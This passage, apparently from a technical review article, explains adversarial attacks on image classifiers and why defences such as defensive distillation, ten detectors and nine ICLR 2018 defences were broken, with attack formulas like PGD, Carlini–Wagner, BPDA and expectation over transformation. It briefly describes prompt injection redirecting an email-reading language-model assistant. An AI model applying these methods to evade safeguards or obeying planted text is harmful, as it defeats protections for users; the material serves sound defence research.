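# Principled methods and problem-specific fixes in robust machine learning: which hold up under attack

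## What separates a principled defence from a patch

Robust machine learning is the study of building models that keep working when their inputs are designed to fool them, damaged or unlike their training data. It grew quickly after 2013, when researchers found that tiny, deliberate changes to a picture could make an accurate image classifier name the wrong object. Many defences followed, but most did not last. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that later attacks bypassed more than fifty defences from leading machine-learning venues. One explanation is that the failed defences were patches, fixes aimed at attacks their designers already knew, and that methods based on statistics and optimisation hold up better. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "principled" means, and people use the word in at least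 four senses.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term and showed, in experiments on handwritten digits, that the effect has little to do with ordinary noise. Changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a classifier's accuracy to 0%. Random noise more than ten times as large made the digits hardly readable to people, but about half were still classified correctly. Many of the altered digits also fooled other networks, including networks trained on different images.

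How well a defence works depends on the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, which a threat model specifies. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody can say what result would prove the defence wrong. Attackers' goals differ. A malware author, for example, wants malicious code to pass as harmless and gains nothing when harmless code is flagged as malicious.

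A perturbation budget, ε, usually defines the attacker's capabilities. It is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm (a mathematical measure of size). Under the ℓ∞ norm, a common choice for images, no pixel value may change by more than ε. A typical budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real threats poorly, since a malware author can rewrite as much of a program as he likes provided it still does its damage. They defend the budget on the grounds that a model that fails against small, bounded changes will almost certainly also fail against a less restricted attacker.

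A demanding test assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the model, its weights and its defence. Cryptographers have likewise long followed Kerckhoffs' principle, which assumes that the enemy knows the system and relies only on a small secret that is easy to replace and that nobody can extract by querying. New randomness drawn for each input qualifies as such a secret, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

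An adaptive attack is one designed after the defence is fixed, by an attacker who knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that tests without adaptive attacks have very limited value. Researchers tuned the existing attacks against earlier defences, so an off-the-shelf attack can fail on a new defence even if the model is not robust. This usually happens because of gradient masking. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's loss (its numerical measure of error) fastest. A defence that scrambles the gradient stops those attacks, but the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who knows about the scrambling can estimate the gradient from repeated queries or switch to a different loss. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the same advice for language models and uses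 non-adaptive attacks only as a baseline.

### The linear case, and the standard attack

In a linear classifier the worst case needs no search at all. Write an image as a list x of numbers, with a weight list w of the same length and a label y equal to +1 or −1. The classifier's answer is the sign of w·x. The quantity y(w·x), called the margin, is therefore positive when the answer is right, and the larger it is the further the answer is from flipping. Now let an attacker add a change δ with no entry larger than ε. The margin moves by y(w·δ), which is a sum with one term per input, and the attacker can push every term down separately by choosing δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ). Each input then costs the classifier ε|wᵢ|, and the margin falls to

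y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. If every weight has size 0.01, then ‖w‖₁ is 30.72, and an attack with ε = 8/255 can reduce the margin by about 0.96. This is enough to change the class of an image with a comfortable margin of 0.9, though no single pixel changes visibly. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, so their average effect is zero and their typical effect is about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller than the attack's. The attacker's advantage grows with the dimension because the effect of aligned changes is proportional to the number of inputs, while the typical effect of random changes is proportional only to its square root.

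Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on logistic regression, a linear model, trained to tell 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, a large perturbation, though people can still read the digits. They also proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly, a claim that has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many regions, and that the network computes a different linear function in each. The arithmetic above is exact for linear models, but for deep networks it is best taken as an illustration of how small changes add up.

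In a deep network the gradient therefore has to stand in for the weights, and it changes as the input moves. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient, an attack called the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent (PGD), now the standard attack, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

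Here L is the loss, θ the model's parameters, α the step size and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the input. The operator Π projects the result back into the budget, which under the ℓ∞ norm means clipping each pixel value to within ε of the original. The attack usually starts at a random point within the budget and may run for a thousand steps. For another norm, the attack replaces the sign of the gradient with the direction of steepest ascent in that norm.

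Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. PGD can miss adversarial examples, so robust accuracy measured with PGD is an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack may lower the measured figure.

### Four senses of "principled"

A patch for the linear classifier starts from the attack. The designer might add altered images to the training set with the right labels, or build a detector for the faint speckle that such images share. Both may work against the images in hand, but an attacker can compute new ones against the new model. A less obvious kind of patch targets a habit of known attackers, such as their reliance on gradients. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines a network in which each layer keeps only its k largest values and sets the rest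 to zero. Small changes to the input then make the output change abruptly, which makes the gradient useless to an attacker, as the designers intended.

A principled designer might instead train against the worst case. This is easy for the linear model, where the lowered margin, y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁, replaces the ordinary one in the training loss. Nobody can compute the exact worst case for a large network, so adversarial training approximates it with new attacks computed against the current model as it trains. The patch also trains on attack images, but its images are stored and stay fixed as the model changes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on fresh one-step attacks, and its error under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This result overstates the method's robustness, since they tested with the same weak attack they trained on.

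A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set alters the model's output on a given input. In the linear model, the margin provides this proof directly, since an image with a margin above ε‖w‖₁ is safe from every attack within the budget, including attacks that nobody has invented. This is stronger than the evidence for a patch, which is a list of attacks that failed. However, Carlini and colleagues point out that a certificate covers only the inputs someone has checked, which makes it weaker than a proof in cryptography.

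People also call a defence principled when a general theory motivates it, even if the theory puts no bound on the worst case. Training on random noise is a simple example. It is reasonable to expect a model that has seen many noisy copies of an image to ignore small changes, and this argument, unlike the case for a patch, does not depend on any particular attack. But the argument concerns the average change, and an attacker picks the worst one, so the defence can fail in the same way as a patch. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on two kinds of random noise, the error rates under the one-step attack were 86.2% and 90.4%, hardly different from having no defence.

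In the remaining sense, which has little to do with training, a principled defence restricts what the system can do, so that a fooled model does limited harm. For example, a language-model assistant that reads its user's email may encounter a prompt injection, which is text a stranger has planted to redirect the assistant. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases is a patch, whereas denying the email-reading component any power to send money is a principled defence, because it works however the stranger words the message. The stranger may still be able to misuse any actions the designer has to permit.

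### The case for principle, and a quarrel about it

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues began with a guarantee and looked for a training method to match, instead of answering specific attacks one by one. The guarantee comes from robust optimisation, which chooses parameters to minimise the worst loss over a set of allowed changes to the input. The rest of the debate depends on their claim that this principled approach leads to methods that are reliable and, "in a certain sense, universal".

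If the worst loss that any allowed change to an input can cause is small, then by definition no allowed change can fool the network. But projected gradient descent (PGD) finds only a high loss, with no proof that it is the highest. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points, saw that the final losses clustered closely together, and conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher peaks might exist. The mathematics therefore supports the objective of minimising the worst loss, but confidence in any trained network rests on experiments.

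In December of the same year, a wider argument began over the value of such foundations. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, now NeurIPS, gave its test-of-time award to Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht for a 2007 paper on kernel machines, an older family of learning methods. Rahimi, then at Google, said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy (Synced, 2017). He meant that the field had accumulated techniques that worked but that nobody understood, and he called for more rigour.

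Yann LeCun of Facebook, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the charge insulting and wrong. He argued that working devices have almost always come before their theory, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought the attitude had already done damage. By his account, the field dropped neural networks for more than ten years because they came with no guarantee of convergence, and favoured methods with proofs despite plain evidence that neural networks worked. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under the street light when you know you lost them elsewhere. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, accepted his point about practical goals but argued that someone who wants to understand the terrain does well to start where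 the light is good.

The two sides were closer than the speech suggested. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Recht and Rahimi explained that by rigour they mainly meant better controlled experiments, of the kind physicists run, rather than more mathematical theory. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches are important and asked for "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would let newcomers follow.

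The exchange was about machine learning in general, but past success is much weaker evidence when there are attackers. A telescope that works this year will probably work next year, because the stars don't adapt to it. A defence that stopped last year's attacks faces people who have since read how it works. LeCun's street light analogy also applies to robustness, however. Carlini and colleagues observed in 2019 that the best defences without proofs often had an estimated robustness orders of magnitude greater than anyone could certify. A designer who accepts only provable methods may end up with a proof that covers only input changes too small to matter.

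### Why a tally of broken defences settles little

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker needs only one way through a defence, while the defender must show that there is none. No number of failed attacks can prove this. Random testing hardly helps, because Carlini and colleagues calculate that a system that fails on one in a billion inputs has a better than 99.9% chance of passing a million random tests. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) adds that reviewers accept an attack that breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, but expect a defence to hold across many models and datasets. A precise threat model removes some of this unfairness, because the defender then has to answer only for the attacks it covers.

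The other problem is that researchers do not pick defences for re-examination at random. Athalye and colleagues took every defence accepted at one 2018 conference with a claim of white-box robustness but no proof, which excluded two defences with proofs. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences accepted at leading conferences, each based on a different idea, and reported all thirteen results whatever the outcome. Their attacks succeeded against every one, but they declined to say that the underlying techniques have no merit. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a test of whether language models can break defences by themselves, started from a broad crawl of papers and ended with 40 code repositories that its authors could get to run.

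The count of more than fifty broken defences therefore has no proper denominator, so it is not a failure rate for either patches or principled methods. There is even less evidence for language models. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* predicts fewer independent re-examinations because attacks on large models require so much computing, and *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that the problems have become harder to define. A language-model defence may remain unbroken only because nobody has had the money or the motive to attack it.

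What remains possible is to compare defences case by case, with the same three questions for each.

- Did the stated claim survive a determined attacker? The attacker has to stay within the threat model. If the authors of a defence claim robustness up to ε, then an adversarial example that needs a change of 2ε is useful to know about but does not refute them.
- Did the protection extend beyond the conditions it was built for? For an image classifier these might be another norm, rotated pictures or ordinary blur and noise. For other systems they might be a new hospital's scans or an opponent with an unfamiliar strategy.
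- What did it cost? The price may be accuracy on clean inputs, computing time or abilities that the system gives up. Where attacks are rare and mistakes are cheap, Carlini and colleagues note, even a small loss of ordinary accuracy may be too much. Defences that withstand adaptive attacks are not exempt: *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists lost clean accuracy and poor scaling to large models among the drawbacks of adversarial training, and heavy computation among those of certified smoothing.

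## Defensive distillation and ten detectors

Defensive distillation was one of the first defences reported to improve robustness dramatically. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported that it reduced an attack's success rate on handwritten digits from 95.89% to 0.45%. The result held up for less than a year. Other researchers then stopped trying to classify adversarial examples correctly and built detectors to reject them instead. Both approaches are now mostly of historical interest, but the reasons they failed are unusually well understood.

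### How distillation hid the gradient

The last layer of a classifier turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. The usual formula is the softmax, and distillation adds a temperature T to it:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i. Setting T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax, while a high temperature pulls the probabilities closer together.

The designer first trains a network at a high temperature on the ordinary labels and records the class probabilities it gives each training image. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1. The designer then trains a second network of the same shape, at the same temperature, with those probabilities as its labels, and deploys it at temperature 1. Researchers had invented distillation to compress large networks into small ones, but Papernot and colleagues wanted a smoother network that would react less to small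 changes in its input.

The switch back to temperature 1 explains most of what followed. Suppose a network with two classes has learned to give one of them a probability of 0.99 at temperature 20. The odds are 99 to 1, so the difference between the logits divided by 20 must equal ln 99, about 4.6, and the logits must differ by about 92. The slope of the probability with respect to this difference is p(1 − p)/T, or about 0.0005, which is small but still large enough for an attack to use. At temperature 1 the logits still differ by 92, so the other class gets a probability of e⁻⁹², about 10⁻⁴⁰, and the slope is equally tiny. Networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds the winning probability to exactly 1, so the computed slope is 0 and an attack that relies on the gradient has no direction to follow.

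Papernot and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At T = 100, 7,908 of the 10,000 test images had an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. They took the tiny gradients as a sign that the network had become smoother. Their attack, which pushed up to 112 of a digit's 784 pixels to an extreme value, succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1, about 25% at T = 5 and 1.34% at T = 20. The defence required only a second round of training, and accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

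Papernot and colleagues offered general arguments for defensive distillation, so it is not obvious that it was a patch. They showed that a higher temperature makes the output less sensitive to the input if the logits stay fixed, but training changes the logits. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) reported that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at T = 100. The larger logits largely cancelled the division by T. Papernot and colleagues also cited a theorem on when learning generalises, but generalisation concerns new images from the same source as the training images, and an attacker's images come from a different source. They acknowledged that neither argument was a proof. They were less cautious about adaptive attacks, writing of an attacker who knew about distillation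 that "it is not clear how he could exploit this" and predicting that the defence would not start an arms race.

### The attack on the logits

*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method. The same month, Carlini and Wagner broke it with a small modification of the original few-pixel attack. They divided the logits by T before the softmax, which restored a usable gradient, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against a network distilled at T = 100, up from the published 0.45%, and changed about 36 pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, though this comparison is a little unfair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

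Their next attack needed no knowledge of the temperature. The Carlini–Wagner attack, from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looks for an image x′ near the original x that the network assigns to a chosen class t. In its ℓ₂ form it minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

where Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i. The first term is the squared ℓ₂ distance, the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The second is the amount by which the best competing class leads the target, and it stops falling once the target leads by κ. A larger κ therefore produces an image that the network gets wrong with more confidence. The attacker finds the constant c by search. The softmax appears nowhere in this formula, so a logit difference of 92 is simply a number to bring down, and the gradient remains useful all the way.

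The attack, which also has versions for two other norms, succeeded on every image against distilled networks. Distillation raised the average ℓ₂ change it needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. This is a bit harsh for CIFAR-10, where the required change nearly doubled, but a change of 0.60 spread over 3,072 colour values is only about three steps out of 255 for each. High-confidence adversarial examples computed on an ordinary network also fooled the distilled one, so an attacker did not have to work on the distilled network directly. Dividing the logits by T made several older attacks work again but not the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

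The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) classifies distillation as gradient masking. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes a separate test in which distillation made little or no difference to the robustness of networks that process text. It also covers a revised version, in which some of the original designers tried to avoid the masking. By then they thought its most appealing feature was that the defender need not generate adversarial examples. This saves the defender work, but it is not evidence that the defence is effective.

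### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

A detector only has to flag an adversarial image, which sounds easier than naming the object in it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Three use a second classifier trained to recognise adversarial examples. Three use principal component analysis, which describes images by the directions in which they vary most. Two compare the statistical distribution of suspect images with that of clean ones. The last two apply blurring or random noise to the image or the network, so that adversarial examples stop working or become detectable.

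Carlini and Wagner considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first does not know about the detector and runs the Carlini–Wagner attack on the classifier alone. The second knows how the defender trained the detector but does not know its parameters. The third, a white-box attacker, also knows its parameters and tailors the attack to the detector. The table gives the results for the first and third. The last column shows how much further, in ℓ₂ distance, a tailored attack had to move an image than it would have without the defence.

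| Method | Attack not tailored to it | Extra change for a tailored attack (digits / CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Caught 98.5% on digits | 10% / 8% |
| Separate network that reads the image | Caught 98% on digits | 11% / 24% |
| Separate network that reads inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% of clean images flagged | not tested / 34% |
| Principal components of the pixels | Worked on digits, saw no difference on CIFAR-10 | 0% / 0% |
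| Classifier limited to the main components | No separate result | 0% / 0% |
| Principal components of inner layers | Caught 8% on digits, with over 92% of clean images flagged | 0% / 0% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, a two-sample test | Saw no difference | 0% / 0% |
| Density of the last hidden layer | Worked on digits, failed on CIFAR-10 | 85% / 0% |
| Random dropout noise | Caught 75% on digits | 85% / 95% |
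| Blurring | Undid 80% of low-confidence attacks on digits | 0% / 0% |

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know they existed, mainly because the designers had tested them against weak attacks. For example, the network that reads inner layers caught 99% of images from the fast gradient sign method and the few-pixel attack.

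Tailored attacks defeated all ten. Carlini and Wagner counted a detector as beaten only when it did no better than guessing, a stricter standard than a real attacker would need. Their usual method was to treat the alarm as one more class. If the classifier has N classes with logits Z, and D(x) is positive whenever the detector raises the alarm, they defined a combined classifier

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N, and G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ, with n = N

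As long as the largest logit is positive, the extra class scores highest exactly when the detector flags the image. The attacker then runs the ordinary attack on G, targeting one of the original N classes, and any image that succeeds fools both the classifier and the detector. This attack worked every time against the separate network that reads the image.

The dropout detector was harder to evade. It runs the network 30 times with a random half of some neurons switched off and flags an image if the answers disagree too much. Attacking the combined classifier failed here because the detector computes disagreement from probabilities instead of logits, which gives the attack badly scaled values. After this first failure, which a tester could have mistaken for robustness, Carlini and Wagner fixed several random settings in advance and looked for an image that fooled the network under all of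 them. This succeeded 98% of the time.

Keeping the defence's parameters secret gave little protection, because an attacker with only partial knowledge did nearly as well as one who knew everything. The attacker trains a private copy of the defence on other data and attacks the copy with a high κ, hoping that the result transfers to the original. Against the classifier with an extra class, this succeeded 98% of the time and needed only 4% more distortion than against undefended networks. Against the density detector, an attacker with 5% of the training data needed no more distortion than one with full knowledge.

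Selective testing is also less of a concern with these results than with most. The final version of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* explains that the seven papers were the first to propose detectors, so they were not picked for being weak. The failure of all ten detectors is a fair measure of the detectors of that period, though not of all those proposed since.

### Why the traits were not intrinsic

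The detector based on the principal components of the pixels is the clearest example of what went wrong. On images of digits, adversarial examples used the last components much more heavily than clean images did. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the blank border of the standard digit images, where the top two rows of pixels are empty 99.9% of the time. Existing attacks changed border pixels because nothing discouraged it. The detector relied on those changes, so an attacker could avoid it by leaving the border alone. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border, the difference disappeared.

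A trait that every known attack shares may come from the attack algorithm, the dataset or adversarial examples themselves. A detector based on that trait is reliable only in the last case, and examining known attacks cannot show which case applies. An attack searches for any image close to the original that the network gets wrong. A detector adds a condition to that search, and it protects the classifier only if no nearby image meets all the conditions, which none of the seven papers had shown.

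Basing a detector on a textbook statistical test did not make it robust. The test, maximum mean discrepancy, compares two samples by finding the function whose average differs most between them. With enough data, its exact form detects any difference between two distributions. Nobody can compute the exact form in practice, so the detector used a standard approximation. It also needed a batch of images that were either all clean or all adversarial, which is unrealistic. With 50 images, it easily detected the weak attacks. It failed to detect Carlini and Wagner's own attack, even with 100 digits or 10,000 photographs, probably because the test compares raw pixel values and the attack barely changes them.

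The final version of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* concludes that statistical tests will not detect adversarial examples without significant modification. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one approximate test on pixels. The density detector, which examines the network's last hidden layer, did much better on digits, where attackers had to make changes large enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, however, it rated 80% of adversarial examples as more typical of their class than the clean originals. A principled statistical method can still be a problem-specific fix if it tests a trait that attackers are free to change.

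### Whether weak defences add up

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether combining detectors that each make an attack a little harder would make it very hard. They tried three combinations, with up to 100 images for each, and found adversarial examples for all of them.

One combination, feature squeezing, deliberately pairs two methods. It reduces the number of colours to remove small changes to many pixels, and smooths the image to remove large changes to a few. It raises an alarm if the classifier's answers on the original and altered images differ too much. On digits, attacks needed an average distortion of 1.38 with no defence, 3.86 against colour reduction alone and 4.76 against the full detector. On CIFAR-10, they needed less distortion against the full detector (0.601) than against colour reduction alone (0.945). Adding a check should not make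 an attack easier, so the attack on colour reduction presumably missed the closest adversarial examples. Like measured robust accuracy, these figures are only upper bounds on the true values.

He and colleagues also combined three detectors that had not been designed to work together: two separate networks and the density method. The distortion needed on CIFAR-10 rose by about 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18, but was still invisible. The detectors often missed the same adversarial examples. Those built to evade the network that reads the image also evaded the density detector 96% of the time and the network that reads inner layers 43% of the time. Examples built against the density detector evaded the two networks only about a fifth of the time. But an attacker who knows about all three detectors does not have to rely on this overlap and can optimise against whichever one is closest to flagging the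 example.

*ATHENA* (2020) is more hopeful. It concedes that two or three image transformations will rarely cover every attack, and proposes training a separate classifier on each of many transformed versions of the data and combining their answers. Adding more classifiers is unlikely to be enough by itself. The remaining combination that He and colleagues tested had 21 classifiers for the ten digits, one general and twenty specialised, and their attack made every classifier that could vote for the target class do so. The attack needed 81% more distortion than one on a single undefended network. More diverse classifiers might raise that figure, but the relevant test is an attack on the whole ensemble at once.

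### What a beaten detector is still worth

The defenders' best reply is that a detector that stops ready-made attacks is still useful, because many attackers will not bother to learn how it works and write a new loss function, as Carlini and Wagner did. The results partly support this. On digits, two detectors caught at least 98% of images from what was then the strongest published attack, as long as nobody had tailored it to them. Dropout noise made attacks harder even for experts. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* calls it the only method of the ten that was not completely broken, because it made a fully informed attack nearly as hard as one without access to the parameters.

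The extra work for attackers may not last, however, because only the first has to devise a tailored attack, and Carlini and Wagner published their code. The evidence therefore supports using a detector against casual attackers where a missed attack does limited damage, but not relying on one against anyone with a reason to study it. The same distinction matters for filters on language models.

Even the modest use depends on the false alarm rate. Carlini and Wagner thought a practical detector would have to flag well under 1% of clean images. If one image in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that flags 1% of clean images raises about a hundred false alarms for every attack it catches.

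## Nine defences from one 2018 conference

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues ran the closest thing to a side-by-side trial of image defences. They attacked the nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven owed their apparent robustness to gradient masking, and of those, six failed completely and one failed partially. The results don't apply to certified defences, because the trial left out the two defences that had proofs.

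Athalye and colleagues attacked each defence using the attacker knowledge, norm and budget that its designers had specified. If a defence used random numbers, the attacker knew how the defender drew them but not their values. The attacks ran for between 100 and 10,000 steps. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in many finely divided classes, an attack had to make the classifier give one particular wrong answer, chosen at random, because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman is only a minor error.

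### Three kinds of masking and their remedies

Defensive distillation masked gradients through training, which pushed the logits so far apart that the softmax's gradient nearly vanished. The seven ICLR defences masked them through their design, sometimes unintentionally. Athalye and colleagues call this "obfuscated gradients" and distinguish three kinds.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative. If a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.1, for example, pixels of 0.62 and 0.621 both become 0.6, so the computed gradient is zero. But an attacker with a budget of 0.031 can raise the 0.62 pixel to 0.651, which rounds to 0.7. An attacker who follows the gradient would miss this change, even though rounding roughly triples its size before it reaches the classifier.

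The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes two passes through a network: a forward pass to get the answer, and a backward pass to work out how the answer depends on each input. Write the defended classifier as f(g(x)), where g is a step that cleans the image. The attacker runs the real g on the forward pass but replaces it on the backward pass with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Cleaning should leave most images almost unchanged, so g(x) ≈ x, and the simplest replacement is no cleaning at all:

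∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

Each gradient is then slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but over many steps the direction is good enough. Using the replacement on the forward pass too is much less effective or fails entirely, because the attacker is optimising against a different classifier from the one in use.

A stochastic gradient comes from a defence that randomises the network or its input. One ICLR defence enlarges each image slightly, to a random size, and pads the edges at random to fill a fixed frame. The gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. The remedy, expectation over transformation, is to attack the average instead. If t is a random transformation, then

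∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇f(t(x)) ]

so the attacker can draw several transformations, compute a gradient for each and take the mean. Ten draws per step were enough against stochastic activation pruning, which switches off neurons at random. The designers of the random-resizing defence had thought of attacking a wide range of random patterns and dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues did it, and reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong on ten random draws out of ten.

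Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that run a long loop of computation, g, before classifying. The backward pass multiplies the slopes of all the steps. A hundred steps with a slope of 0.5 give about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred with a slope of 2 give about 10³⁰, neither of which an attacker can use. The attacker can avoid differentiating the loop by changing variables. He writes the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and then searches over z.

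Defense-GAN is the clearest example. It trains a generator G, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into a realistic handwritten digit. To classify an image, it searches for the z whose digit G(z) is closest to the image and classifies that digit instead. The idea is that adversarial examples don't look like real digits to the generator, so the search removes whatever the attacker added. Athalye and colleagues took h = G and minimised

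‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is small when the classifier is wrong. They found an adversarial example for every digit they tried, with about one and a half times the distortion that an undefended classifier needs. All of these examples were digits that the generator could produce, which refutes the idea behind the defence. The working version of Defense-GAN nevertheless held up better than the idea did. Its search is imperfect and tends to shift even a generated digit a little, which spoiled these attacks. A separate attack with BPDA succeeded only 45% of the time. The one partial survivor among the seven therefore owed its survival to a flaw in its search.

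### The nine results

In the table, accuracy means robust accuracy within the stated budget. Figures for different datasets are not comparable, because handwritten digits are much easier to defend than CIFAR-10 photographs, and ImageNet photographs are much harder.

| Defence | Idea | Tested on | Designers' result | Re-measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turn each pixel value into a string of 0s and 1s | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 50% alone, 80% with adversarial training | 0% alone, 30% with adversarial training |
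| Input transformations | Crop, compress or rebuild the image before classifying | ImageNet, small ℓ₂ budget | Over 60% for the best versions | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detect attacks by an image's distances to its neighbours inside the network | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Their own tailored attack never succeeded | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switch off neurons at random | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Tested only with one-step attacks | 0% |
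| Random resizing and padding | Change the image's size and position at random | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 32.8% under their strongest attack | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replace the image with a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replace the image with the closest generated one | Digits, small ℓ₂ budget | Attack fooled the best version under 5% of the time | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Train on fresh PGD attacks | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Claim held | 47% |
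| Cascade adversarial training | Train on one-step attacks and on attacks against an earlier network | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

PixelDefend uses much the same idea as Defense-GAN. Its designers argued that adversarial examples lie in low-probability regions of the distribution of natural images, and they used a generative model to move each image back to a more probable one. They dismissed an attack on the whole system as impractical because the gradients would vanish and the attack would take too much computation. BPDA avoids both problems by skipping the purification loop on the backward pass. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

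Ma and colleagues did not intend their local intrinsic dimensionality measure as a defence, but they argued that it was hard to evade because their own tailored attack never worked. That attack failed because an image's nearest neighbours change as the image is altered, so the gradient computed for the current neighbours points the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues instead produced high-confidence adversarial examples against the classifier alone, as Carlini and Wagner had done with earlier detectors. The detector passed 97% of these examples as clean, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

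### How thermometer encoding failed

The four designers of thermometer encoding, including Goodfellow, wanted to break the near-linear behaviour of neural networks. Their starting point was a 2014 theory by Goodfellow and colleagues that this behaviour causes adversarial examples. With ten levels, the encoding replaces a pixel value x with ten digits, where the k-th digit is 1 if x is greater than k/10 and 0 otherwise. A small change to a pixel therefore either leaves the network's input unchanged or makes it jump. For example, 0.66 and 0.68 both become 1111110000, but raising 0.69 to 0.71 changes the seventh digit from 0 to 1.

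The slope of each digit is zero everywhere except at its threshold, where it does not exist, so ordinary PGD cannot run. The designers wrote their own attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent, for the encoded images. Against that attack, the encoding alone gave 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding adversarial training with the same attack, at seven steps per image, raised accuracy to 80%. Adversarial training without the encoding gives 47%, so this looked like a large advance.

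The designers' own results contained a sign of trouble, because an attacker with no access to the defended network did better than one with full access. Adversarial examples computed on a separate, conventionally encoded network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%.

For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues needed a smooth function that resembled the encoding. They used

τ̂(x)ₖ = min( max( x − k/10 , 0 ) , 1 )

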